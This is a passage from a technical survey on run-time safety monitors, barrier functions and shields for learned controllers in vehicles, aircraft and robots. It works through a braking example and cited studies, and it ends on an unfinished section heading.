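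A proof about the machine does not extend to the network when the two agree only on samples. The simplest solution is to deploy the machine instead of the network. If the network performs noticeably better, the engineer can run the machine beside it and have the monitor reject any network command that differs from the machine's by more than a set margin. The proof then needs to cover all commands within that margin of the machine's.

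### From a verified set to a run-time check

Suppose the engineer now has an invariant set of memory states, and a proof that every command the controller issues from inside it, for readings in the permitted range, has some useful property, such as never exceeding a certain acceleration. The monitor can then do the following at each step, before it passes on the command:

1. check that the reading is within the range that the proof assumed;
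2. read the controller's memory state and check that it lies in the set;
3. if either check fails, treat the command as unacceptable and use the backup controller's command.

The shape of the set determines how long the second check takes. A box around sixteen numbers requires 32 comparisons. For a star set, the monitor may have to solve a small linear program. For a hybrid zonotope, it may have to solve a problem with binary variables, which in the worst case may take too long for a control loop. Drawing a simple box around a complicated set makes the check fast again, but the box also contains states that the original proof didn't cover, so the engineer has to prove the property again for the whole box.

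This check raises an alarm when the memory leaves the invariant set. If the readings are in range, that can happen only if something has corrupted the memory or the weights, the list of persistent items was incomplete, or the proof ignored something real, such as rounding in the controller's arithmetic. A statistical anomaly detector, by contrast, can raise an alarm over a state that is merely rare, because it compares the memory state with typical ones.

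The membership test cannot show whether the controller's memory matches the world. The quadrotor policy that oscillated when its velocity signal arrived late is a likely example. Every delayed reading was still an ordinary reading, and the resulting memory state may have been an ordinary one for a different quadrotor, in which case the test would have passed it.

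## Limiting the controller's commands whatever it remembers

A quadrotor policy whose memory describes the wrong vehicle can do harm only through the commands it sends. If the monitor has the correct physical state and lets through only viable commands, the quadrotor stays safe however the policy computed them.

### Viable commands

A command is viable if the system is still safe after it and the backup controller can still keep it safe from there. For the vehicle approaching the wall, the backup is full braking at 5 m/s², which takes $v^2/(2\cdot 5)$ metres from speed $v$. The commanded acceleration $a$ holds for $T = 0.1$ s, so the monitor admits it if

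$$d - vT - \tfrac12 aT^2 \;\ge\; \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2 \cdot 5}$$

The left side is the distance remaining after the step, and the right side is the distance the vehicle would then need to stop.

Suppose the vehicle is 11.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s and the controller asks for 2 m/s². The left side is 10.49 and the right side 10.404, so the monitor admits the command. One step later the vehicle is 10.49 m from the wall at 10.2 m/s. If the controller asks for 2 m/s² again, the left side is 9.46 and the right side 10.816, so the monitor rejects the command and brakes. The vehicle stops about 0.09 m short of the wall. (If the two sides were equal, it would stop touching the wall, so a real monitor would subtract a buffer from $d$.)

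The 0.09 m is the margin $m = d - v^2/10$ when braking began. One step of full braking reduces both the distance to the wall and the stopping distance by $0.1v - 0.025$, so $m$ stays the same. Braking is therefore viable whenever $m$ is at least zero. The monitor either brakes or passes a command that leaves $m$ at least zero, so by induction $m$ never becomes negative.

The memory state $h_t$ appears nowhere in this argument, which holds even for a controller that picks commands at random.

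Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule, from a safe set, where some permitted control can keep the system indefinitely. The largest safe set is the viability kernel. For the vehicle, the kernel is the set of states with $m \ge 0$. For most machines nobody can write the kernel as a short formula, so engineers need other ways to decide whether a command is viable.

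### A boundary computed in advance

Engineers can compute a safe set before the machine runs and store it as a function $h(x)$ of the physical state $x$, with $h(x) \ge 0$ inside the set. The monitor uses a model to predict the state after the proposed command and accepts the command if that state is in the set. The set must be invariant under the backup controller, meaning that the system stays in the set once the backup takes over.

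This requires very little computation at each step, and the main difficulty is finding the set. Hobbs and colleagues list several methods, including Lyapunov functions (energy-like quantities that decrease as the system settles) and solutions of the Hamilton-Jacobi equations on a grid. They warn that these methods generally do not scale to machines with many state variables, and that the resulting sets can be much smaller than the largest possible one. A stored set is also computed for one model of the machine, so a change in load or brakes may require computing it again.

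### Looking ahead while the machine runs

The alternative is to store only a small backup set of states that are easy to recognise as safe, such as a car standing still away from obstacles or a fixed-wing aircraft flying a clear holding circle. At each step the monitor simulates the proposed command followed by the backup controller. It admits the command if the whole simulated path obeys the rules and ends in the backup set. For the vehicle at 10.2 m/s, this means simulating 21 steps of braking. Auto GCAS similarly predicts a recovery path and pulls up when that path meets the terrain plus a buffer.

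With this method, an engineer only has to update the simulation when the machine changes. But the method depends on accurate prediction, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that longer predictions can be more sensitive to noise. If the machine's behavior is uncertain, the monitor can compute a reachable set instead of a single path. If the vehicle's brakes might slow it at anywhere from 4 to 5 m/s², the worst-case stopping distance from 10.2 m/s is 13.0 m instead of 10.4 m. The monitor would then have rejected the first acceleration too.

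The monitor's safety depends on which controller it simulates. A popular policy simulates the primary controller and lets it continue as long as its predicted path breaks no rule. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show with a three-state example that this can be unsafe. The vehicle has the same problem. At 3 m from the wall and 10 m/s, it can no longer stop, but it will still be about 2 m away after the next step. A longer horizon doesn't solve this in general, because a violation can become unavoidable before it comes within any fixed horizon.

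This policy has a further drawback when the learned controller has memory. To predict the controller's commands, the monitor would need a copy of the network, its current memory state and a forecast of its future readings, so safety would again depend on the memory. The monitor needs none of these to simulate the proposed command followed by the backup.

### Control barrier functions

The monitors described so far switch abruptly between controllers. A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual. The filter uses a function $h$ of the physical state that is at least zero in the safe set, and it limits how fast $h$ may fall:

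$$\dot h + \kappa h \ge 0$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\kappa$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. More general versions replace $\kappa h$ with any increasing function of $h$ that is zero at zero. The condition lets $h$ fall quickly far from the boundary, but tightens to allow no fall at the boundary itself. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the controller's proposal. For machines whose motion depends linearly on the command, finding this command is a quadratic program, which a computer can usually solve quickly.

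For the vehicle, $h = d - v^2/10$ gives $\dot h = -v - va/5$, and the condition becomes

$$a \le -5 + \frac{5\kappa h}{v}$$

At 11.5 m and 10 m/s, $h$ is 1.5. With $\kappa = 1$ the limit is −4.25 m/s², so the filter brakes hard where the earlier check still allowed acceleration. With $\kappa = 10$ the limit is 2.5 m/s², and the request for 2 m/s² passes unchanged. At the boundary the limit is −5 m/s² for any $\kappa$, which is the most the brakes can deliver.

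The condition guarantees safety when the filter enforces it continuously, but each of the vehicle's commands holds for 0.1 s. At 10 m/s and 11.4 m from the wall, with $\kappa = 10$, the filter allows an acceleration of exactly 2 m/s². After 0.1 s at that acceleration, the vehicle is 10.39 m from the wall and needs 10.404 m to stop, so it touches the wall even though the condition held when the filter checked it. Preventing this requires calculating a buffer, and two centimetres is enough here.

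The designer must also find an $h$ for which there is always a permitted command that satisfies the condition. In general, this again means finding an invariant set. The command must also affect $\dot h$ directly. For the vehicle, $h$ could not be the distance alone, because the distance changes at rate $-v$, which doesn't contain $a$. Hobbs and colleagues mention extensions of the method for such cases.

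Hobbs and colleagues also compared switching with barrier filtering on a simulated vehicle like this one, while the primary controller constantly commanded full acceleration. They tested each method with a stored boundary and with online simulation. All four versions kept the vehicle in nearly the same region, though the barrier filters were slightly more conservative. The barrier filter with a stored boundary was the only version that didn't need a backup controller to define its safe set, but they still recommend having one in case the filter's optimization finds no solution.

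### Certificates that a network learns and a solver checks

When a safe set is too complicated to derive by hand, a neural network can learn it. Such a certificate is a guess until someone has verified it. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, train a small network $V$ whose output should be zero or below inside the safe set (the opposite sign convention from $h$). They require two properties:

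- every state with $V \le 0$ obeys the safety rule;
- from every state with $V \le 0$, one step of the backup controller leads to another state with $V \le 0$.

During training, an ensemble of decision trees estimates which regions of the state space violate these properties, and the network trains on examples from those regions. Once the search stops finding violations, an exact solver checks the properties over the whole domain. If it finds a counterexample, training resumes. The table gives averages over three random starts. The "share certified" is the fraction of good states that the certificate includes. A state is good if the backup controller, starting from it, broke no rule for 100 simulated steps.

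| System | State variables | Share certified | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 97.4% | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.6% | 1,287 s |
| Model racing car | 4 | 61.6% | 1,729 s |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 45.0% | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 69.9% | 1,732 s |

An earlier training method, which searches for violations one point at a time, certified 49.0% of the good states for the robot arm in 7,955 seconds but produced no certificate for the car within 150 minutes. Even with the new method, the cart's certificate excludes more than half of the states that its backup controller could handle, so a monitor would intervene unnecessarily in many of them.

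At run time, the filter predicts the next state under the proposed command and passes the command if $V \le 0$ at that state. In five simulated runs of the racing car with randomly placed obstacles, the primary controller alone crashed every time and the backup controller alone crashed four times. With the filter, the car never crashed, and the filter overrode the primary controller 58.2% of the time on average. The filter also steered a physical car past six obstacles on a track.

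If the proof's conditions had held, the backup alone would have kept the car safe from any certified starting state. It crashed four times, so some of its runs must have started outside the certified set or departed from the verified model, which assumes a free corridor of constant width. The proof also assumes that a learned network exactly reproduces the car's motion under the backup controller, and it doesn't cover the filter's braking when the car leaves the certified set. The zero crashes in five tests are encouraging, but they don't follow from the proof.

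### Black-Box Simplex

A backup controller that works well may be just as hard to verify as the primary one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to verify it in advance. Their monitor always holds a permanently safe sequence, which is a finite list of commands that keeps the system safe if the machine executes the list and then repeats the last command forever. At each step:

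1. the primary controller proposes a command;
2. an unverified backup planner extends it into a full sequence that starts with that command;
3. the monitor checks the sequence by simulation or, if there is uncertainty, by computing reachable sets;
4. if the sequence is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one, and otherwise the monitor keeps the old sequence;
5. the machine executes the first command of the stored sequence, and the monitor removes that command from the list.

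The stored sequence is safe at the start, and the monitor replaces it only with sequences it has checked, so every executed command belongs to a safe sequence. If a check takes too long, the monitor continues with the old sequence, which reduces performance but doesn't endanger the system. The method requires an initial safe sequence, a sound model and knowledge of the current state. Miller and colleagues classify the method as safe only if every state that currently breaks no rule is also recoverable, but the inductive argument above doesn't use that condition.

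Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the primary controller keeps full control if its commands always leave some permanently safe sequence available, the planner always finds one, and the monitor always accepts it.

They tested the method in simulation with controllers that they knew to be imperfect. In one test, 12 robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. The monitor rejected a proposed sequence ten times, and the robots never came closer than 1.724 units, against a limit of 1.7. In another, groups of simulated F-16s used neural networks that come from a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft:

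| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex (limit 1,500 ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | unsafe | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were also safe, but they pushed the aircraft much further off course than necessary. Black-Box Simplex kept them closer to the direct paths the primary controller commanded.

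How fast the checks run depends on the model. For seven robots with simple linear motion, computing the reachable sets took 1.5 milliseconds with sensor error and 2 milliseconds with disturbances. The F-16 model needs much more computation, and its simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft. A full crossing of the 90,000-foot circle lasts about 112 seconds, so one processor would need about 30 seconds to simulate it for 15 aircraft, while the controllers choose a new command every two seconds. Shorter plans and parallel processors would reduce the time, but an engineer would have to show that the checks finish often enough for the primary controller to remain useful.

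### When the controller can try again

So far the controller has proposed one command per step. Many learned controllers generate several candidates, or propose another when the monitor rejects the first. A monitor that looks accurate on each candidate can fail when used with such controllers.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft preprint, give an example in which every candidate is non-viable and the monitor wrongly admits each one with probability 5%. If the errors are independent and the controller keeps trying until it succeeds, the probability that the monitor admits at least one of $k$ candidates is

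$$1 - 0.95^k$$

This probability is 40% for 10 candidates and 92% for 50. The controller doesn't have to be malicious, since retrying is enough to raise it. The increase depends on how the monitor's errors are related. If the monitor makes the same error on all candidates, retrying adds nothing. In the worst case, the candidates' error probabilities add up and reach 100% with 20 candidates.

Their first theorem identifies what the monitor must get right instead. Let $\hat A_t$ be the set of all commands that the monitor would admit at step $t$, and let $A_{\text{viable}}(x_t)$ be the set of commands that are really viable in the physical state $x_t$. Then the probability that a non-viable proposal reaches the actuators, for the worst possible controller, is

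$$P\big(\hat A_t \text{ contains a command outside } A_{\text{viable}}(x_t)\big)$$

The theorem holds because a proposed command reaches the actuators only if it is in $\hat A_t$, so a non-viable command can get through only if the set contains one. Conversely, if the set contains a non-viable command, a controller that knows the state and the set can choose it. The guarantee therefore holds for every controller exactly when every command in the set is viable. The theorem covers controllers with any kind of memory, including those replaced mid-run.

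The stopping-distance check satisfies this requirement. At a distance of 10.49 m and a speed of 10.2 m/s, it allows only accelerations from −5 to −4.57 m/s², all of which are viable. This interval depends only on distance and speed, so the controller can't change it by making repeated proposals. By contrast, a monitor that scores each command with a learned critic or a few random simulations has a new chance of error with every proposal. A controller with memory could make this worse by storing which bad proposals got through and repeating them.

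Over a whole run, Wan and colleagues bound the probability of breaking the safety rule by

$$\sum_{t} \bar\alpha_t + \eta$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ bounds the probability that the admitted set is unsound at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the probability that the design-time safety case for the backup and the viable set fails. The sum grows quickly. At 50 commands per second, an hour contains 180,000 steps, so a total risk of 1% allows about $5.6 \times 10^{-8}$ per step. They recommend making the admission calculation deterministic, so that it adds no random error of its own and the statistical risk comes only from estimating the state.

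The "exactly when" applies to letting through non-viable commands, not to accidents. A non-viable command lacks a guarantee but may turn out to be harmless. Wan and colleagues therefore claim only that a sound set, combined with a valid safety case for the backup, is sufficient for safety, not that it is necessary.

### What breaks the argument

The controller must be able to reach the actuators only through the monitor. If it can sometimes write to them directly, the monitor's guarantee doesn't apply to those commands. The monitor itself can also contain a bypass. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rule that skips the check when the controller reports high confidence. A controller whose memory is badly wrong might report high confidence just when its command is unsafe. The monitor can safely use the controller's output to remove commands from a sound set, but must not use it to add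 any.

The monitor must not take its estimate of the physical state from the controller's memory, even though that memory can hold a good estimate, as the quadrotor policy's did of the thrust-to-weight ratio. If a vehicle's controller held an estimate of brake strength and the monitor used it, one error could make the controller issue a bad command and the monitor approve it. The monitor therefore needs its own sensors and its own estimate. If these cannot distinguish two physical states that require different commands, a second theorem by Wan and colleagues limits what any monitor can achieve.

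The model of the machine can also be wrong. If the brakes in the worked example deliver 4 m/s² but the monitor's model uses 5, the vehicle begins braking 10.49 m from the wall at 10.2 m/s and hits it at about 4.5 m/s. Delay has a similar effect. If the brakes act one step late, the vehicle travels another 1.02 m first, about twelve times the margin it had. The usual remedy is to add bounded errors to the model and admit a command only if it is viable for every error within the bounds. This works if the bounds are correct, but it makes the monitor more conservative.

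Finally, the backup has to work when the monitor switches to it. Full braking isn't a safe backup with a lorry close behind, even if the stopping distance is correct. The Auto GCAS requirements that Hobbs and colleagues describe forbid an automatic recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed, during aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow. A failed navigation unit could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. These exclusions are sensible, but they mean the guarantee doesn't hold in those conditions. Backups for different rules can also conflict. A manoeuvre that avoids the ground may take a drone out of its permitted airspace.

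### Intervening too often

A monitor of this kind must assume that the next command could be the worst one it allows, so it may interrupt the task by taking over from a controller that was about to act correctly. The designers of Auto GCAS considered such interruptions serious enough to rank "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" and second only to "do no harm". In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers counted a recovery as nuisance-free if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground.

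Miller and colleagues argue that much of the caution in run-time assurance is avoidable. Their example has a safe state, an unsafe state, and a third state from which the primary controller would return to the safe state but the backup controller would fail. A monitor that requires the backup to work at all times never lets the system leave the safe state, so it never uses the primary controller, even though using it at every step would be safe.

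They therefore treat switching as an optimisation problem and use reinforcement learning to train a network that chooses between the two controllers. The network receives a reward of 1 for each step on which it uses the primary controller and a large penalty for an unsafe state:

$$p = -\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^{n}(1-\gamma)}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards, and $n$ is the number of states. The total discounted reward for a run cannot exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and dividing by $\gamma^n$ makes the penalty outweigh that total even if the violation comes late. If a safe policy exists, the policy with the highest modified reward is therefore safe. In the experiments, $n$ was the maximum length of a run. With $\gamma = 0.995$ and 400 steps, the penalty for one violation is about 1,500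 times $r_{\max}$.

They compared the trained switch with one based on reachable sets, over 100 randomised runs of each scenario:

| Scenario | Primary controller in use, trained switch | Primary controller in use, reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Vehicle following a leader | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| The same with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
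| Four followers and an obstacle | 46.8% | 53.8% |

Neither switch caused a violation in these runs. The trained switch was faster, taking 3 to 6 milliseconds per decision, while the reachability switch took up to 876. But the trained switch used the primary controller less in two of the five scenarios, which Miller and colleagues attribute to imperfect training.

The theorem applies to an optimal policy, and training doesn't guarantee finding one, so the evidence that the trained switch is safe comes from the tests. No failures in 100 independent runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The comparison with the reachability switch is also less direct than it looks, because in every scenario except cruise control that switch checked whether the primary controller's predicted path broke a rule, which is the unsafe policy described earlier. In cruise control, the reachability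 switch used a properly recoverable set, and the trained switch used the primary controller more than three times as much. But in a separate cruise-control test from a fixed start, the reachability switch violated the safety rule, which a sound implementation starting inside that set should never do.

For a controller with memory, the bigger problem is that the gain relies on the theorem's assumption that the next physical state depends only on the present one and on which controller is chosen. A primary controller with memory might bring the system back from the risky state after one history and crash it after another. The theorem could still apply if the state included everything in the controller's memory, but then the switch would depend on that memory, and any update to the controller could invalidate the switch.

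A designer can reduce interventions without relying on the primary controller by improving the backup or the model, because either can enlarge the set of viable commands. If the designer assumed that the vehicle's brakes deliver at least 4 m/s², and tests show that they always deliver at least 5 m/s², the latest safe point to start braking from 10 m/s moves from 12.5 m to 10 m before the wall, whatever is in the controller's memory.

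## Monitoring when the state is partly hidden or the rule concerns the past

The stopping-distance check works without memory because the monitor receives the vehicle's exact distance and speed, and its rule (stay off the wall) does not depend on past events. If either condition fails, the current reading no longer determines which commands are acceptable, and the monitor needs its own memory. Like the controller's memory, it can be wrong or be lost. But engineers choose what the monitor's memory contains, so they can prove properties of it that they could rarely prove of a learned network.

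### One check with an inaccurate range finder

Suppose the range finder is accurate to ±0.5 m and the speedometer correctly gives 10 m/s. The range finder reads 11.5 m, and the controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². That command would be viable if the distance were exactly 11.5 m. But the vehicle could be anywhere from 11.0 to 12.0 m away, so the monitor has to check the command at 11.0 m. After the step, the vehicle would have 9.99 m left and need 10.404 m to stop, so the monitor rejects the command. The most it can allow is holding the present speed.

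An earlier reading can let the monitor admit a command it would otherwise reject. If the finder read 13.0 m one step ago, the vehicle was at least 12.5 m away then. It has travelled 1.0 m since, so it is at least 11.5 m away now, and the monitor can admit the 2 m/s² command.

### State estimates as sets

The general form of this reasoning is a set-valued estimate, which contains every physical state that the monitor cannot rule out. At each step the monitor:

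1. moves every state in the set forward with the model, using the command that the machine actually executed and allowing for disturbances;
2. removes the states that could not have produced the new reading;
3. admits a command only if it is viable in every state that remains.

Wan and colleagues use the term "common admissible set" for the commands that pass the last test. Shrinking the estimate can only enlarge this set, so better sensors reduce needless interventions. Safety depends on the estimate containing the true state.

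Without the speedometer, the monitor depends much more on its memory. At steady speed, two readings 0.1 s apart determine the speed only to within 10 m/s, which is too imprecise to be useful. Readings one second apart determine it to within 1 m/s, but by then it may be too late to stop. If the finder read 21.5 m a second ago and 11.5 m now, the set of possible states includes a vehicle 11 m from the wall at 11 m/s, which needs 12.1 m to stop even under full braking.

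The monitor avoids this by allowing a command only if it keeps the whole set of possible states inside the viability kernel. Full braking keeps every state in the kernel inside it, and removing states from the set can't move the set outside, so a set that starts inside the kernel stays inside. The monitor would have begun braking earlier, while the speed was still uncertain.

### State estimates with probabilities

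Many sensors have no hard limit on their error, so no bounded set is certain to contain the true state. The monitor can instead use a confidence set, which contains the true state with high probability. Wan and colleagues point out several ways to get that probability wrong, including combining separate intervals. If 13 quantities each have a 95% interval and their errors are independent, all 13 intervals contain their true values only 51% of the time.

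Another mistake is to treat a guarantee for each step as if it covered the whole run, when the risks of the steps add up. A single guarantee for the whole run avoids this sum and limits the probability that the true state ever leaves the estimate to at most $\Gamma$. If the admission calculation is deterministic, the probability of breaking the safety rule is then at most $\Gamma + \eta$, where $\eta$ is again the probability that the safety case for the backup fails.

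The guarantee also has to hold for every controller. Engineers often calibrate confidence sets on recorded runs of one controller. If that controller has memory, it may later drive the machine in ways those runs never included, even though its weights haven't changed. Sets that rely only on hard limits on sensor error and disturbances don't have this weakness.

### How much uncertainty costs

The second theorem of Wan and colleagues sets a limit for any monitor, however it estimates the state. Take two physical states, $x$ and $x'$, and a command that is viable in $x$ but not in $x'$. Then

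$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

- $\alpha$ is the monitor's permitted risk: in state $x'$, the set of commands it admits contains a non-viable one with probability at most $\alpha$.
- $\beta$ is the permitted loss of usefulness: in state $x$, the monitor fails to admit the command with probability at most $\beta$.
- $\delta$ is the total variation distance between what the monitor observes in the two states, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any event. It is 0 if the observations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap.

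In $x'$, admitting the command is an error, so the monitor admits it with probability at most $\alpha$. The monitor's decision depends only on its observations, and replacing $x'$ with $x$ changes the probability of any event defined by those observations by at most $\delta$. The monitor therefore admits the command in $x$ with probability at most $\alpha + \delta$.

For the vehicle at 10 m/s, accelerating at 2 m/s² is viable at 11.5 m but not at 11.4 m. If the range finder's error is equally likely to be anywhere within ±0.5 m, its reading falls between 11.0 and 12.0 m when the true distance is 11.5 m, and between 10.9 and 11.9 m when it is 11.4 m. The two ranges share 90% of their length, so $\delta = 0.1$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the monitor can admit the command at 11.5 m at most 11% of the time.

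Memory helps if the errors are independent. With ten readings, $\delta$ rises to $1 - 0.9^{10} = 0.65$, and the limit on usefulness rises to 66%. If the sensor instead has a constant offset, ten readings are no better than one.

The limit applies to one command in one pair of states. It hardly matters here, because 1.9 m/s² is viable at both distances and the monitor can always admit that command. It becomes a serious restriction when the two states require opposite commands, such as swerving left and swerving right. The designer must then either show in advance that one of the states cannot occur or have the backup take over.

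### Shields under partial observation

A shield is a safety filter that lists the actions allowed in each situation. Engineers compute it from a discrete model. With partial observation, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which actions have random outcomes and readings only partly reveal the state. Because the exact state is unknown, the shield can instead look up the actions allowed for the set of states that fit the history.

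To compute the list, the designer first discards every set that contains an unsafe state. The designer then discards every set from which every available action might lead to a discarded set, and repeats this step until there are no more sets to discard. The shield then allows only the actions that can't lead to a discarded set.

Checking each state separately would not be enough. Suppose a robot is about to enter a junction with a drop on one side, and its sensors can't tell which side. Whichever side the drop is on, one turn is safe, but no turn is safe in both cases. The shield therefore has to stop the robot before the junction. (The vehicle never had this problem, because full braking is right in every state in the kernel.)

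The drawback is the number of sets, which is about a million for a model with 20 states. In *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, van der Maas and Junges (2025) note that researchers have studied shields much less under partial observation than with a fully known state. Their example, by Carr, Jansen and colleagues, handles qualitative rules, which don't set a numerical limit on the probability of a violation.

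### Learned monitors with a proof

Van der Maas and Junges produce monitors that raise an alarm when a violation is too likely. They describe the system with a hidden Markov model, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, where each state produces a reading.

Their example is a car that is on a dry road, on ice or off the road. Its sensor reports "icy" both when the car is on ice and when it is off the road. From the dry road, the car moves onto ice with probability 0.9 and leaves the road with probability 0.1. From ice, it returns to the dry road with probability 0.5, stays on ice with probability 0.25 and leaves the road with probability 0.25. Once off the road, it stays there.

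After the readings "dry, icy", the car is off the road with probability 0.1. After "dry, icy, icy", three paths remain possible:

| Path after the dry stretch | Probability |
|---|---|
| ice, then ice | 0.225 |
| ice, then off the road | 0.225 |
| off the road, and still off | 0.1 |

The car is off the road in 0.325 of the total 0.55, or 59%. If the acceptable risk is 25%, the correct monitor raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row. This monitor is a finite automaton and does not have to calculate probabilities while the car drives.

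For larger models, a learning algorithm called L* builds candidate automata by querying the model about whether particular sequences of readings should raise an alarm. Once a candidate is complete, a verifier searches all sequences up to a fixed length for a missed hazard or a false alarm. Any error it finds goes back to the algorithm as a new example. If the verifier finds none, the monitor is correct for that model on sequences up to that length.

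The verifier took 6 seconds to check one monitor against a refuelling model with 132 states and about $10^{22}$ possible sequences of up to ten readings. Van der Maas and Junges also trained monitors without the verifier, testing each candidate on up to 100,000 random sequences instead. In 6 of 38 benchmarks, the resulting monitor missed alarms.

Sequence length is the main obstacle. For a three-state icy-road model and a two-state monitor, one check took at most a second for sequences of up to 10 readings and 21 minutes for sequences of up to 25. At 50 readings per second, 25 readings cover half a second.

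A hidden Markov model has no commands in it, so its probabilities include the effects of the controller's behaviour. If that behaviour depends on the controller's memory state, the model must include that state, and the proof is valid only for that controller. A shield doesn't have this limitation because it accounts for every action the controller might choose.

### From a rule about the past to an automaton

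Even perfect sensors don't help when the rule itself refers to earlier events. Consider a drug pump that does one thing each minute. It gives a dose ($D$), takes a blood reading ($R$) or waits ($W$). The rule is that two minutes after every dose, the pump must take a reading. In linear temporal logic, where $\square$ means "at every step" and $\bigcirc$ means "at the next step", this is

$$\square\,(D \rightarrow \bigcirc\bigcirc R)$$

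Building a monitor starts with deciding what it must remember, which here is only the readings that are still due. Readings can be due in one minute, in two minutes, at both times or at neither, so the monitor needs four states, plus a fifth for a broken rule. Each minute, it checks that any reading due now has taken place, moves any remaining deadline one minute closer, and adds a new deadline if the pump gave a dose.

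| State | Reading due | After a dose | After a reading | After waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ | none | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | $q_0$ |
| $q_1$ | in 2 minutes | $q_2$ | $q_3$ | $q_3$ |
| $q_2$ | in 1 and in 2 minutes | broken | $q_3$ | broken |
| $q_3$ | in 1 minute | broken | $q_0$ | broken |

On its own, this automaton reports a violation only when it happens. Suppose the blood sensor needs a minute to warm up, during which the pump can only wait. If the sensor is cold when the automaton is in $q_1$, a second dose leads to $q_2$, where a reading is due in one minute. The sensor can't be ready in time, so the second dose makes a violation unavoidable, but the automaton doesn't report a fault yet.

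*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) solves this by treating the physical state and the automaton state as a pair. Designers find a region of pairs from which the backup controller can obey the rule forever. At run time, the monitor gets several future commands from the primary controller and simulates the machine and the automaton together. If the simulated run reaches the region without breaking the rule, the machine executes the first command and the monitor stores the rest. If not, the machine follows the commands stored earlier back to the region, and the backup takes over. The argument still holds if a primary controller with memory later issues different commands from those it gave the monitor.

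The method covers only rules whose violation becomes certain after a finite time. It excludes "the robot eventually reaches the charger", because no finite run can break that rule.

### Rules with deadlines and measured quantities

The pump's rule deals with discrete events. Many rules for physical machines concern measured quantities instead, and signal temporal logic expresses these with numerical limits and time intervals. In *Runtime Assurance from Signal Temporal Logic Safety Specifications*, Baird and Coogan use a rule adapted from engine monitoring. A quantity $y$ must stay within 10% of 1, but it may leave that band for up to two seconds if it then returns for at least two seconds:

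$$\neg(y \text{ in band}) \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,2]}\,\square_{[0,2]}\,(y \text{ in band})$$

Here $\Diamond_{[0,2]}$ means "at some time in the next two seconds" and $\square_{[0,2]}$ means "throughout the next two seconds". It can take four seconds to decide whether the rule held at a given moment, so at any time it may still be undecided whether the rule held during the last four seconds. If $y$ left the band 1.5 seconds ago, it has half a second to return, whereas if it left just now it has two seconds, even though its present value and speed can be the same in both cases.

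The filter stores those four seconds of past states. At each step it searches for a sequence of future commands that satisfies the rule at the coming moments and at every past moment where the outcome is still undecided. The sequence must also lead to a state from which a known strategy can obey the rule forever. Among such sequences, the filter chooses one whose first command is closest to the controller's proposal.

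The search is a mixed-integer program, which combines continuous variables with yes-or-no choices. Its worst-case difficulty grows very quickly. For a simulated system with two state variables, each decision took about 10 milliseconds with one-second steps and 43 milliseconds with quarter-second steps. Baird and Coogan note that the approach suits fairly simple rules with short time spans.

### Shields with a budget for risk

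History also matters when a rule limits probability, such as allowing at most a 10% chance of ever reaching a bad state. A risky action that would have been acceptable after a cautious start is unacceptable if the controller has already taken most of the permitted risk.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield of the usual form can both guarantee such a rule and leave every safe controller alone. Their proof uses a small example in which a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms. Each room has a safe action and a fatal one, and the rule permits a 50% chance of disaster. A controller obeys the rule if it takes the fatal action in only one room, but breaks it if it takes the fatal action in both. The shield sees only the room that the robot enters, so it can't tell these controllers apart. Allowing the fatal action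 in both rooms would be unsafe, and blocking it in either room would interfere with a controller that obeys the rule.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that stores the state of a rule automaton and a budget, which is the probability of violation the controller is still allowed. With each action, the controller must also propose a new budget for every possible next state. Each new budget must be at least an upper bound on the probability of violation from that state under the safest behaviour. The shield accepts the proposal if the expected new budget doesn't exceed the current one.

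Suppose the budget is 0.10, and an action leads to a risky state with probability 0.2 and to a harmless one otherwise. From the risky state, even the safest behaviour has a 0.3 chance of violation. The expected budget is at least $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$, so the shield can accept the action, and the controller can assign the remaining 0.04 to later steps. If engineers know only that the probability of reaching the risky state is between 0.1 and 0.4, the shield uses 0.4. The expected budget is then at least $0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$, which exceeds 0.10, so the shield blocks the action.

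In the two-room example, the controller would assign a budget of 1 to one room and 0 to the other, which gives the shield information about the controller's intended behavior that the usual shield lacked. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, for the model and under mild assumptions, their shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe one. However, the learned controller must produce budgets as well as actions, so engineers can't simply attach the shield to an existing network. A poor choice of budgets makes the shield more restrictive later but can't make it unsafe.

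### Barrier functions that remember

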